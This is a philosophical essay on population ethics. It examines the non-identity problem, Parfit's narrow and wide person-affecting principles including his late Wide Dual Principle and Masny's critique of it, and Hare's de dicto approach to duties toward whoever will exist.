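# Wide person-affecting principles and the replacement of one future population by another

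## The problem of replacing one possible population with another

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect how many people will exist, who they will be and how well they will live. One of its central puzzles is how to judge a choice that replaces one future population with another. Suppose a policy we choose today means that the people alive in five hundred years are different people from those who would otherwise have lived, and have worse lives. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has left none of them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. Most people still feel that something has gone wrong. Such replacements are the hardest cases for person-affecting principles, which try to explain judgements of this kind by what is good or bad for people. Impersonal principles appeal instead to how much good the world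 contains.

### The non-identity problem

*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) describes three women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will have a disease that kills at forty. With the treatment, the child will live to eighty. Sarah wants a child, but any child she conceives will have this disease and die at forty, after a life that is otherwise well worth living. If Clare conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a healthy child who will live to eighty.

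Ruth ought to take the treatment, because refusing it would be much worse for her child. Most people would say that Sarah may have her child. Most would also say that Clare ought to wait, but Ruth's reason does not apply to her. If Clare waited two months, she would conceive a different child, and the one she could have now would never exist. Forty good years are not worse for him than no life at all.

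Parfit compared Clare with Sarah to argue that Clare's treatment of her child, such as harming him or violating his rights, cannot be what makes her act wrong. Sarah gives her child the same life that Clare gives hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. Clare differs in that she could easily have had a different child who would have lived twice as long. So whether an act is wrong can depend on how another act would have affected people who never exist. This argument assumes that Sarah does nothing wrong, which anyone who thinks it wrong to have a child with a fatal disease can deny. But that is hard to deny in this case, because the disease has no effects before it kills, and the child's life, though fairly short, would probably be well worth living.

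The same structure appears on a larger scale when a community chooses between two energy policies. The cheaper one adds to global warming, and in later centuries the floods, droughts, heat waves and hurricanes greatly lower the quality of many lives and end many of them early. The more expensive policy would avoid this, but it would also lead to different people existing. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a large policy alters the details of people's lives, including whom they marry and when they conceive, and that a child conceived even seconds earlier or later would almost certainly grow from a different sperm cell. To avoid disputes about identity, he relied on a weaker claim, roughly that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did. These differences spread from one generation to the next, and he thought that after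 three centuries a community would plausibly contain no one who would have existed under both policies. He asked how many of us could claim that we would exist if nobody had invented railways or motor cars.

So the cheaper policy is not worse for the people who live with its effects, including those the floods kill. This conclusion worried Parfit, who wrote in a 1983 paper that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument", since he did not want people to care less about the remote effects of social policies (quoted in Hoffmann 2020, *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*).

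The argument needs a moral premise as well as facts about conception. Parfit gave it in two strong forms, one for outcomes and one for acts:

- The Narrow Telic Principle: one of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one.
- The Narrow Deontic Principle: an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.

On the narrow principles, the cheaper energy policy cannot make things go worse, and choosing it cannot be wrong, because it is worse for no one. Present people pay less. The people who will live under it would not have existed under the other policy, and their lives are worth living, so existing is not worse for them than never existing. (This holds whether or not being brought into existence also benefited them, a kind of benefit that Parfit, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, called existential.) The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining what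 is wrong with such a choice when it makes nobody worse off.

Some philosophers accept the result. David Boonin accepts half of it. He thinks these choices can make things go much worse without being wrong, which shows that one can hold the principle about acts without holding the principle about outcomes. Others think we have a moral reason against the cheaper policy, but a weaker one than if its bad effects were worse for particular people. Parfit called this the Two-Tier View and rejected it in favor of the No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference that the effects are worse for no one.

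An appeal to rights might seem more plausible for whole populations than for Clare. If we use up resources that later generations need, we may bring people into existence with a right to equal opportunities that no one could have fulfilled. Parfit replied that people who are glad to be alive might waive this right, though he admitted that he could not assume all of them would. His other reply seems to me more damaging, because it does not depend on people being glad to be alive.

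Suppose that the people who live after the resources run low still live far better than we do now, but less well than the different people who would have existed if the resources had lasted. No plausible theory of rights entitles the people who do live to more, yet there is still a loss in quality of life.

### Welfare, numbers and the total view

To compare whole populations, we need some measure of how well people live. Parfit used a numerical scale for the welfare of a person's whole life, with zero as the limit of a life worth living. Someone at level 1 has a life barely worth living, and someone at level 50 receives about fifty times as much good over a lifetime. He warned that real differences in welfare are much less precise than such figures. The figures also do more than rank lives from worse to better, since any principle that adds up welfare needs a fixed zero and a common unit.

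Choices also differ in whether they affect who will exist and how many people will exist. In a same people case, such as Ruth's, the same people will exist whatever she does. In a same number case, such as Clare's, the choice determines who will exist but not how many people will. Sarah's is a different number case, because she chooses whether one more person will exist.

Parfit proposed a principle, Q, for same number cases, in which the same number of people would live in either outcome. According to Q, it would be bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q gives the expected answer about Clare. But it does not apply when the numbers differ, and Parfit thought that very many of our choices affect both how many people will live and who they will be. He wanted a more general theory from which Q would follow, and gave it the placeholder name Theory X.

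The total view is an obvious candidate. It holds that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. It explains why Clare should wait without mentioning who would be worse off, since eighty years of good life contain more welfare than forty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many moral philosophers in the 1980s thought it obvious that the solution was to replace the person-affecting idea with an impersonal theory, of which total utilitarianism is the standard example.

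A drawback of the total view is that quantity can make up for any loss of quality. Ten billion people at level 80 have a total welfare of 800 billion, so the total view ranks any population of more than 800 billion people at level 1 above them. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the general claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. He compared it to finding the greatest mass of milk in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers deny that the conclusion is repugnant, or argue that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it.

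Narrow principles only partly solve this problem. If the huge population consists of the original ten billion people, now at level 1, together with many newcomers, the original people have lost a great deal, so the larger population is worse for someone. If it consists entirely of different people, nobody has lost anything, and narrow principles imply that it is no worse.

### Neutrality and the two meanings of "wide"

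The total view also implies that, other things equal, the world is better for every additional person with a good life. Many people do not believe this. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley turns the second half of this slogan into a principle about acts: when all else is equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives. If the options are to create Bobby at level 100 or to create no one, we may do either.

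People who accept neutrality usually also claim that we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, explains the appeal of this pair of views in terms of who could complain. A person with a bad life is in some sense the victim of whoever created her, but there is no victim when we decline to create someone who would have been happy.

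It matters that neutrality is a claim about what we may do, because it runs into difficulty as a claim about the value of outcomes. Suppose that creating Amy at level 1 and creating Bobby at level 100 are each exactly as good as creating no one. Then creating Amy is exactly as good as creating Bobby, which is the result people wanted to avoid in Clare's case. Neutrality about what we may do doesn't have this consequence, because we can be permitted to create Amy or no one, and permitted to create Bobby or no one, and still be required to create Bobby when the options are Amy and Bobby.

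Thornley uses that last choice to classify person-affecting views, a label he reserves for views that include neutrality. Narrow views permit us to create Amy at level 1 when we could have created Bobby at level 100 instead, while wide views require us to create Bobby. Thomas also uses "wide" and "narrow" to describe verdicts on what we ought to choose. In his example, we can replace three future people who would have slightly good lives with three others who would have better ones, at some cost to an existing man, Adam. The wide verdict is that we ought to make the replacement, and the narrow verdict is that we ought not to, because Adam is the only person with a complaint.

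Parfit's Wide Principle ranks outcomes. It holds that one of two outcomes would be in one way worse if it would benefit the people in it less than the other outcome would have benefited the people in that one. The words "in one way" allow other considerations to affect which outcome is worse overall. The ranking also does not settle what we must do, since Parfit thought that we are sometimes required to act in ways that do not make things go best, as when we save our own children rather than a larger number of strangers.

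The two kinds of theory agree about Clare but may disagree about other cases. Parfit believed that a population at level 100 would be better than a population half its size at the same level. He also believed that it would be wrong for all of us to choose thousand-year lives that made us unable to have children, even if ending human history this way would be worse for no one. Both beliefs are hard to reconcile with neutrality. Thornley nonetheless lists Parfit's essay among the wide person-affecting views, which is doubtful on Thornley's own definition.

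Readers who confuse Parfit's wide principle with wide views will misjudge which of them an objection applies to. If a set of permissions gives odd results when we make choices one after another, that is a problem for wide views but not for Parfit's ranking of outcomes. A view that consists only of permissions and requirements is likewise unaffected if Parfit's principle turns out to rank outcomes just as the total view does. It is safest to use "wide principle" for Parfit's ranking and "wide view" for the classification that Thornley and Thomas use.

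### Three test cases

Suppose that ten billion future people will live at level 80 unless we replace them with other people. Present people are equally well off in every option. The two future populations share no members, which is a fair assumption about the further future given Parfit's estimate of three centuries. The replacement can take three forms.

| People who exist instead of 10 billion at level 80 | Their total welfare, against 800 billion | Ranking on the total view |
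|---|---|---|
| 10 billion others at level 30 | 300 billion | Worse |
| 100 billion others at level 30 | 3,000 billion | Better |
| 100 billion others at level 79 | 7,900 billion | Better |

The swap for ten billion people at level 30 has the same structure as Clare's choice, but on a vast scale. Q and the total view both imply that the swap makes the outcome worse. The narrow principles do not imply this, because present people lose nothing and no future person exists in both outcomes.

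The total view condemns replacing ten billion possible people at level 80 with ten billion others at level 30, but its objection disappears once the worse-off population exceeds about 26.7 billion. If a hundred billion people would live at level 30, the total view ranks that outcome higher, and anyone who thinks that we must always bring about the greatest total would have to make the exchange. Yet each of the hundred billion would live exactly as well as each of the ten billion at level 30. Someone who objected to the first replacement because people would live at 30 where others could have lived at 80 may well think that the objection still stands.

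The swap for a hundred billion people at level 79 tests whether a principle condemns too much. Each person is only slightly worse off than the person she replaces would have been, and there are ten times as many good lives. A principle based only on how well each person lives will also count against this swap, and its defenders must either accept that or explain why a drop from 80 to 79 can matter less than the additional lives.

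We can then decide between the positions by asking whether each one condemns the swap, and in which forms, and whether its verdict, or its reason for the verdict, differs from the total view's. Condemning the swap when ten billion people would live at level 30 is not enough to establish a difference, because the total view also condemns it, on the ground that 300 billion is less than 800 billion. Someone who condemns it because the replacements would have less good lives than others would have had gives a different reason. We can see whether that reason leads to different verdicts by considering the case where a hundred billion people would live at level 30, and the choice between creating a happy person and creating no one.

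## Parfit's wide principle

Parfit first set out the wide principle in chapter 18 of *Reasons and Persons*, where he rejected it because it seemed to imply the Repugnant Conclusion. More than thirty years later he changed his mind. In an essay he sent to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* on 1 January 2017, the day before he died, he argues that a wide principle offers the best solution to the non-identity problem and that his old reason for rejecting it was a bad one. The draft had no notes or conclusion and ended with the word "unfinished". McMahan, who edited it, supplied references and corrected small mistakes.

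### The version of 1984

Narveson, who was neutral about making happy people, made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which Parfit called the Person-affecting Restriction, is that we should explain the part of morality concerned with human well-being entirely by what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. The second is that we cannot benefit anyone by causing her to exist. People who accept both claims will see no reason to add happy people to the world. But someone can accept the first and reject the second. If we benefit people by giving them lives worth living, and benefit them more the better their lives are, we can compare two populations by how good each outcome would be for the people in it, even when nobody belongs to both.

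Suppose a community uses up its resources, and the people who live later have worse lives than the different people who would have lived if it had conserved those resources. Using them up benefits these later people, who owe their existence to that choice, but less than conservation would have benefited the others. This explains Q, Parfit's principle for same number cases, in terms of what is good for people. Parfit distinguished this explanation from a play on words. If a fourteen-year-old girl has a child now instead of later, we can say this is worse for "her child" only if the phrase covers every child she might have. The wide principle compares the smaller benefit to one particular child with the larger benefit another child would have received.

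"Less good for people" becomes ambiguous when the two populations differ in size. We compare the sums of benefits that people receive under the Wide Total Principle, and the benefits per person under the Wide Average Principle. The total version leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, as the total view does. Parfit thought that the person-affecting wording made this conclusion harder to resist. We can deny that more happiness is always better, on the ground that people are not mere containers for happiness, but it is harder to deny that it would be better to benefit people more.

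The average version avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it ranks a history in which Eve and Adam have superb lives and no children above one in which millions of people live almost as well. It also gives the wrong answer about suffering. Suppose that either ten people will be in agony for fifty years, or ten million people will be in equally bad agony for fifty years minus a day. The average is slightly better in the outcome with ten million victims, so the average version ranks that outcome higher. Parfit therefore ended the chapter without a wide principle he could accept.

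### How existing can be a benefit

Every wide principle depends on the claim that we can benefit people by causing them to exist. Many philosophers deny this. In Parfit's summary of their argument, an outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. Never existing could not have been worse for us, since there would have been no "us". So being caused to exist cannot have benefited us.

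Parfit answers by denying that benefits are comparative in this way. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship is good in itself, not because it is better than something else. The same is true of most other good things in a life. He contrasts this with the goodness of a sports team, which does consist in its relation to other teams, because we cannot tell how good it is until it plays them. If a good life is good in the way that friendship is, we can benefit someone by giving her that life, whatever would have been true of her otherwise.

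McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, puts the claim in terms of "good for" and "better for". If it were better for a person to exist than not, it would have been worse for her never to exist, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. Saying that existence is good for her has no such implication, since it only requires that the good things in her life outweigh the bad ones. We can still compare the sizes of these benefits. In one of McMahan's examples, we can create a person who lives to eighty, create the same person but have him live to sixty, or create nobody. The longer life is better for him than the shorter one, though neither is better for him than never existing. We can also compare benefits to different people, as Parfit did in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. If Jack is often depressed and his life is only just worth living, while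 Jill's life is excellent, then causing Jack to exist was good for Jack, but much less good for him than causing Jill to exist was for Jill.

This shows that the idea of an existential benefit is coherent. To show that we should accept it, Parfit appeals to lives that are bad. Suppose that Sam will either exist and suffer for fifty years or never exist. Almost everyone agrees that it would be worse if Sam existed. But if all harms were comparative, we could not explain this by any harm to Sam, because if he never existed, there would be no Sam for whom that was better. Parfit thinks it would be worse because the suffering would be bad for Sam. If Sam already existed and we filled his life with suffering, we would clearly harm him, and the same suffering is no less bad for him if we bring it about by creating him.

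If harms need not be comparative, it is hard to see why benefits should be. Some people accept existential harms but deny existential benefits, so they can object to creating Sam without having any reason to create happy people. Parfit thinks this view could not be true. One might consistently hold that both harms and benefits are comparative, but not that only benefits are. At most, our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them. McMahan reaches much the same position in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*. He calls it ad hoc to claim that good and bad states have value in different ways, and argues that the difference between harming and benefiting supports only a weaker asymmetry, which leaves some moral reason to create lives worth living.

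The parallel with Sam will not persuade everyone. Someone who thinks that all harms and benefits are comparative can say that Sam's existence would be worse because it would add suffering to the world. Parfit replies that we don't need such an impersonal principle, but that does not make the principle false. His argument works best against people who object to creating Sam because of what it would do to Sam.

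The appendix to *Reasons and Persons* contains a different argument, about saving lives. On one strict account of benefit, we benefit someone only if we make her better off than she would otherwise have been at that time. If being dead is not a way of being badly off, this account implies that we do not benefit a drowning child by saving her. Most of us would make an exception for saving life. Parfit asks why we should not also make an exception for causing someone to exist, which is unusual too. If he benefited from having his life saved just after it started, he need not deny that he benefited from having it started. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but it is a good reply to anyone who rejects existential benefits merely because they lack a feature that all other benefits have.

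A remaining objection is that we wrong nobody when we fail to create a happy person, because nobody exists to complain. Parfit accepts that this has some moral force, but he adds that if we do create people with good lives, they will have reasons to be grateful to us, and that morality is not only about avoiding complaints. We could avoid complaints by doing nothing, but we can give people reasons for gratitude only by doing something good for them. He promises to return to this objection, but the draft breaks off before he does.

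### Narrow and wide comparisons

Using the idea of existential benefits, Parfit compares the Wide Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less, with what he calls the Weak Narrow Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people. The Weak Narrow Principle is weaker than the Narrow Telic Principle because it allows that outcomes can be worse in other ways. When the same people would exist whatever we do, the Wide and Weak Narrow Principles always agree. They differ when some people would exist in only one of the outcomes. In the further future, where the two populations may have no members in common, the Weak Narrow Principle has no implications, while the Wide Principle still ranks the outcomes.

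Parfit's main objection to narrow comparisons is that they can form a cycle. His Case Two has three possible outcomes. Each extra year of life is an equal benefit, and the outcomes don't differ in any other morally important way.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

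Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he lives twenty years longer in B. So A is worse than B for Tom, and B is not worse than A for anyone. Similarly, only Harry exists in both B and C, and he lives twenty years longer in C. Only Dick exists in both C and A, and he lives twenty years longer in A. On the narrow principle, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A.

"Worse than" in this sense is like "always loses to" among sports teams, where a circle is possible. Parfit grants that we could use the phrase this way. But it would then be a poor guide to what we should prefer or do, since we could change the world in a series of steps, each for the better, and end up with a worse world than we started with. On the Wide Principle, all three outcomes are equally good because each gives one person a life of eighty years and another a life of sixty, so there is no circle.

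Case Three has four people, two of whom exist in each outcome.

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | never exists | never exists | 120 |
| E | never exists | 60 | 25 | never exists | 85 |
| F | never exists | never exists | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Kate is the only person who exists in both D and E, and she lives ten years longer in E. Ruth is the only person who exists in both E and F, and she lives five years longer in F. Narrow comparisons therefore rank D below E and E below F, although it seems obvious that D is the best of the three and F the worst. The comparison of D with E goes wrong because it counts Kate's ten extra years but leaves out the seventy years Mary would live in D and the twenty-five Ruth would live in E. The Wide Principle counts all of these years and ranks D above E and E above F.

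Cases like these are less damaging to the Weak Narrow Principle than Parfit suggests when he calls them decisive. As he states it, the principle implies only that D is *in one way* worse than E. That may well be true, because Kate does lose ten years. A defender could accept that Mary's seventy years matter more, and say that the narrow comparison was never meant to be the whole truth about well-being. Case Three does refute the view that only narrow comparisons bear on how good outcomes are for people.

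### Giving existential benefits less weight

Someone who wants to keep both kinds of comparison can hold the Two-Tier View, which Parfit discusses, citing McMahan. On this view, existential benefits are real but have less moral weight than ordinary benefits, which make a person better off than she would otherwise have been. The philosopher Bykvist, who supports a moderate position of this kind, explains that in one sense we can benefit people who already exist but cannot benefit people by creating them, and that this might give us a stronger reason to help those who already exist.

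One of McMahan's examples shows the appeal of the view. We can cause the next person to exist to be someone who will live to eighty, rather than a different person who would live to sixty. Or we can prevent someone who will exist in any case from dying at sixty, so that she lives to eighty. Both acts add twenty years. But failing to help the person who will exist anyway would be worse for her, while failing to choose the longer-lived person would be worse for no one who ever lives. McMahan grants that, put like this, the difference seems to matter.

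He then recalls a case from *Reasons and Persons* which suggests that it does not. Two medical programs would each prevent a thousand children from having some disability, and we must cancel one. The first program treats children in the womb. The second tests women before they conceive, so that different children, without the disability, are born instead. Many people think it makes no difference which program we cancel. If the first program could help only 999 children, it even seems better to cancel that one, though this would be worse for 999 people and canceling the second would be worse for no one.

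Intuitions about particular cases therefore do not settle the matter. Parfit's objection to the Two-Tier View is that it can rank outcomes in a cycle. In Case Two, moving from A to B gives Tom twenty more years, which is an ordinary benefit. It also means that Harry exists and lives to sixty instead of Dick, who would have lived to eighty, which is a net loss of twenty years of existential benefit. If existential benefits count for less, Tom's gain outweighs this loss, and B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

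Even a very small discount on existential benefits produces the circle. If ordinary benefits have a weight of 1 and existential benefits a weight of *w*, each move around the circle is an improvement of 20 − 20*w*, which is positive whenever *w* is below 1. The circle therefore arises even if existential benefits count for 99 percent as much as ordinary ones. The Two-Tier View does better in Case Three, where a moderate discount gives the right order, with D above E. It ranks E above D only if Kate's ten years outweigh *w* times the difference between Mary's seventy years and Ruth's twenty-five, which requires *w* to be less than 10/45, or about 0.22.

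The philosopher Larry Temkin offered a way out of the circle in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), which Parfit discusses at some length. Temkin suggested that how outcomes compare may depend on which outcomes are possible. If we can bring about only A or B, A is worse, because it is worse for Tom and better for no one. If we can also bring about C, all three are equally good, because each is worse for one person, by the same amount, than one of the others.

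Parfit answers that the goodness of outcomes cannot vary in this way. It is better if ten people survive than if five do, whether or not anyone was able to save them. Similarly, if A is worse than B, it must still be worse when C is available. This will convince those who think an outcome has its goodness on its own, but those who, like Temkin, think that "better" is sometimes essentially a relation between alternatives will feel that Parfit has assumed what he needed to show.

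What we ought to do, however, can depend on our options. In Parfit's example, we may refuse to save a stranger at great risk to ourselves, though saving him would be admirable. But if we could save both him and a second stranger at the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one. Temkin's suggestion therefore works better as a claim about acts. If only A and B are available, Tom could complain about our choosing A, since it is worse for him and better for nobody else. If C is also available, somebody could make the same kind of complaint whichever outcome we chose, so no one's complaint is justified. Parfit thinks Temkin might be happy to accept this version. Temkin could then agree that "better than" is never circular.

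The distinction between better outcomes and right acts matters more in Case Five. Jack could live to seventy and Jane to eighty, with Sally never existing, or Jack could live to seventy-one and Sally to sixty, with Jane never existing. If none of them exists yet, it seems clear that the outcome with Jane is better, because one more year for Jack matters less than twenty more years in the other life. Suppose instead that Jack is seventy and about to die, and we can either give him another year or cause Jane to exist rather than Sally. Many people would think that we ought to save Jack. Parfit finds this fairly plausible, but he denies that it can be a belief about which outcome is better, because which outcome is better cannot depend on when we compare them. If we ought to save Jack, we ought to do so even though the outcome would be worse.

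Much of the appeal of the Two-Tier View could survive in this form. We could believe that we have stronger reasons to help people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, and also that existential benefits do just as much to make outcomes better. This would not justify much neglect of the future. Parfit warns that if each generation gives lesser benefits to itself rather than greater ones to its successors, the quality of life will keep falling, and the generations together might wreck the Earth. He also thought that it is sometimes wrong to make things go worse for no one in particular, which was the point of his reply to Boonin.

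### Benefits to each and benefits to all

Case Seven is the first case in which the number of people differs between outcomes. Either Tom and Dick will both live to forty, or Tom will live to eighty and Dick will never exist. Most people think the outcome with one long life is better, although both outcomes contain eighty years of life in total. The Two-Tier View explains this, because Tom's extra forty years are an ordinary benefit and Dick's forty years are an existential one. Parfit prefers another explanation. He thinks that when two outcomes give people the same sum of benefits, it is in one way better if fewer people share that sum, so that each receives more.

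We can test these explanations against each other by removing everyone who would exist in both outcomes. In Case Eight, either one person will exist at level 100, or ten other people will exist at level 10. All the benefits are existential, so a discount on existential benefits makes no difference. If, as Parfit believes, most people still think the single life at level 100 is better, the discount does not explain their judgement.

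He therefore distinguishes two ways in which an outcome can benefit people more. It may benefit them more together, or it may benefit each of them more. In same number cases without inequality these always coincide. When numbers differ, they give three versions of the Wide Principle:

- The Wide Collective Principle: one of two outcomes would be in one way better if it would together benefit people more, by giving them a greater total sum of benefits.
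- The Wide Individual Principle: one of two outcomes would be in one way better if it would benefit each person more.
- The Wide Dual Principle: one of two outcomes would be in one way better if it would together benefit people more, and in another way better if it would benefit each person more.

Parfit accepts the Dual Principle. In *Reasons and Persons* he considered both the Collective Principle and the Wide Average Principle, although in the 2017 essay he recalls considering only the first. When everyone in each outcome lives equally well, the Wide Average Principle agrees with the Individual Principle, because the average benefit is then the benefit to each person. The Dual Principle is new mainly in combining the Collective and Individual Principles. The Collective Principle explains why it is far worse for ten million people to be in agony than for ten, even if each of the ten million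 suffers for a day less, and the Individual Principle explains why it matters how good each life is.

On this principle, a population at level 100 is better than one twice its size at level 50, because the total benefit is the same and each person receives more. It is worse than one twice its size at level 100, because each person receives the same and the total is smaller. But if the larger population lives at level 75, each person receives less and people together receive more, and Parfit does not say which outcome is better. He offers only the rough guide that a slight advantage of one kind can be outweighed by a much greater advantage of the other.

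Parfit's main test is Case Ten, in which either one million people will exist at level 1,000 or one hundred billion will exist at level 1. The larger population would receive a total benefit of one hundred billion, about a hundred times the smaller population's one billion, but each person in it would benefit about a thousand times less. Parfit thinks it plausible that the benefit to each person matters more here, and that the smaller population would be better. The Collective Principle alone would favor the larger population.

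Parfit concludes that the Dual Principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion. But Case Ten involves only a particular number of people at level 1, and the Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that *some* number would be enough. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, shows what happens when the number grows. He first asks how to compare one kind of gain with the other. Subtraction doesn't help, because it sets a difference of 999 in the level of each life against a difference of 99 billion in the total. Ratios make better sense of what Parfit wrote. In Case Ten the ratio for each person (1,000) is ten times the ratio for everyone together (100), and Parfit judges this enough to make the smaller population better.

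Masny then supposes that the reverse also holds, so that an outcome is better if the ratio by which its total is greater is ten times the ratio by which each person's benefit is smaller. Suppose the larger population is ten trillion people at level 1. Its total is now ten thousand times greater, while each person's benefit is still a thousand times smaller, so the larger population is better. If we required the first ratio to be a hundred times the second, a large enough population would still be better. The difference from the total view is only in how many people are needed. To be better than a million people at level 1,000, a population at level 1 needs just over a billion members on the total view, just over a trillion if we give the two ratios equal weight, and ten trillion if we use the tenfold rule.

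Parfit might have anticipated this, because he wrote in 1984 that a view on which quality and quantity both have value, with no limit to the value of quantity, still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, only with a larger population. On the last page of the later essay, he adds the belief that if people would live much less well, no gain in the total could make up for the loss in quality. This belief would block the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is not part of the Dual Principle.

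Parfit's belief is also hard to combine with the rest of his view. Masny makes the belief precise by supposing that a greater total can never make up for a drop of more than tenfold in how well each person lives. He then compares a thousand people at level 100 with a million at level 10 and a billion at level 1. At each step the total rises a hundredfold and the level falls tenfold, so by the tenfold rule each step is an improvement. Yet the fall from level 100 to level 1 is too great for any total to make up. The rankings therefore form a circle, the fault for which Parfit rejected the narrow principle. An upper limit on the value of quantity would avoid this circle, but Parfit had found a problem with such limits too. If there is a limit to the value of extra happiness but none to the badness of extra suffering, then a vast population whose lives are far better than ours, but contain some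 intense suffering, would be worse than ten billion people living as we do.

### The three test cases

Parfit did not discuss replacing ten billion people at level 80 with worse-off populations, so the verdicts that follow are applications of his principle, not his own conclusions.

| People who exist instead | Benefit to each, against 80 | Benefit to all, against 800 billion | On the Dual Principle |
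|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion at level 30 | 30 | 300 billion | Worse in both ways |
| 100 billion at level 30 | 30 | 3,000 billion | Unsettled without weights |
| 100 billion at level 79 | 79 | 7,900 billion | Plausibly better |

Replacing the original population with ten billion people at level 30 is worse however we weigh the two kinds of benefit, because people receive less benefit both individually and in total.

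With a hundred billion people at level 30, the total is 3.75 times greater, while each person would have received about 2.7 times more in the smaller population. Neither advantage is "slight" and neither is clearly much larger than the other, so Parfit's rough guide doesn't settle the case. Masny considers two ways of handling such cases. We could call outcomes incomparable when neither ratio is at least ten times the other, but then a great many realistic choices would be between incomparable outcomes. Or we could always favor the outcome with the larger ratio, which he thinks is better. On that rule the swap makes things better, since 3.75 is more than 2.7. If we think benefits to each person matter more, we can give them more weight, for example by squaring their ratio. That raises it to about 7.1, so the swap makes things worse.

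These weights change how many people it takes to justify the loss in quality. The replacement population at level 30 needs more than about 71 billion members if the ratios count equally, and more than about 190 billion if we square each person's ratio, compared with 26.7 billion on the total view. Some number is enough on all of these versions, so anyone who thinks that no number of people at level 30 could make up for the loss needs more than the Dual Principle.

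When a hundred billion people would live at level 79, the benefit to each person is barely smaller and the total is almost ten times greater. This seems to be just what Parfit had in mind when he said that much greater benefits to all can outweigh slightly greater benefits to each. But the tenfold rule narrowly fails to favor the larger population, because the ratio of the totals is 9.875 and the rule requires about 10.1. This does not make the case a hard one, since Masny took the number ten from a single example of Parfit's and no one has a reason to draw the line exactly there.

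These figures assume that everyone within a population lives equally well. Parfit set inequality aside, but it causes serious trouble for the idea of benefiting "each person more". If we measure the benefit to each person by the average, and give the two ratios equal weight, it can be better to add one person with a terrible life to a happy population than to add ten people whose lives are worth living but below the average. Masny instead proposes that an outcome is better for each only if, roughly, the people in it are nowhere worse off, and that the total decides when neither outcome passes this test. But suppose that one of the ten billion people would live at level 20 and the rest at level 80. The smaller population could then no longer outweigh the hundred billion people at level 30 by being better off, because one of its members would be worse off than all of them. The total alone would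 decide, and the larger population would be better.

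## Duties to whoever will exist

Parfit's wide principle depends on existential benefits, and many philosophers doubt that there are any. They can try to show in another way that Clare ought to wait and have the healthier child. In an ordinary sense, not waiting is worse for her child, and this sense involves no comparison between a life and never existing. But it is hard to show that this sense matters morally.

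### Two readings of "her child"

"The mayor is richer now than ten years ago" can mean that the woman who is now mayor has become richer. It can also mean that whoever is mayor now is richer than whoever was mayor then, even if neither person has become richer. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said).

"Conceiving now is worse for Clare's child" is ambiguous in the same way. The de re reading is about the particular boy she conceives, and it is false because he would otherwise never have existed. The de dicto reading compares him with the child she would have had instead, and it is true because he gets forty years of life and the other child would have had eighty.

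Parfit treated the second reading as a play on words in 1984 but later found more use for it. In *On What Matters* (2011), he used "general person" to mean a group of possible people, one of whom we will create, and allowed that a choice like Clare's can harm a general person. According to Johansson's *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* (2018), Parfit stressed that the phrase is only an abbreviation and that a general person is no more a person than the Average American is.

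The philosopher Caspar Hare gives the best-known defense of the de dicto reading. In his summary, we sometimes have to ask how things would have gone for whoever would have stood in your place, whether or not that other person ever exists.

### Why not count only actual people?

Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, describes a view he calls moral actualism: the moral status of an act depends only on how it affects actual people, meaning those who exist at some time in actual history. On this view, a person who never exists has no interests for us to respect. One of Hare's objections is that actualism makes the status of an act depend on whether the agent performs it.

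Suppose we can either create a person whose life would contain nothing but pain or create nobody. Under actualism, if we create her, she is actual, so her suffering counts and we have acted wrongly. If we create nobody, she is never actual, so her suffering doesn't count and it would have been permissible to create her. Actualism therefore cannot explain why, if we refrain, we were required to do so. It also cannot guide people who are still deciding, since they must know what they will do before they can work out what is permissible.

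Actualism can also lead to obligations that nobody could fail to meet. Suppose existing is good for people. If Clare conceives now, her son is the only one of the two children who is actual, and conceiving now was good for him, so she ought to have conceived now. If she waits, then by the same reasoning she ought to have waited.

We might repair the view by judging each act by its effects on the people who would exist if the agent performed it. Creating the person in pain is then wrong whether or not we do it. But this doesn't resolve Clare's case, because neither of her possible children would be worse off for having been born, so both of her options are permissible. To get the expected answer, we have to count the interests of the child she doesn't have. But if we give them the same weight as anyone's, we seem to have a duty to every happy child whom nobody conceives.

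Hare considers several other proposals, finds them wanting, and settles on what he calls a role-affecting approach. It depends on the difference between two comparisons:

- One outcome is better *de re* for a person than another if she is better off in the first than she herself is in the second.
- One outcome is better *de dicto* for the occupant of a role than another if whoever has the role in the first is better off than whoever has it in the second.

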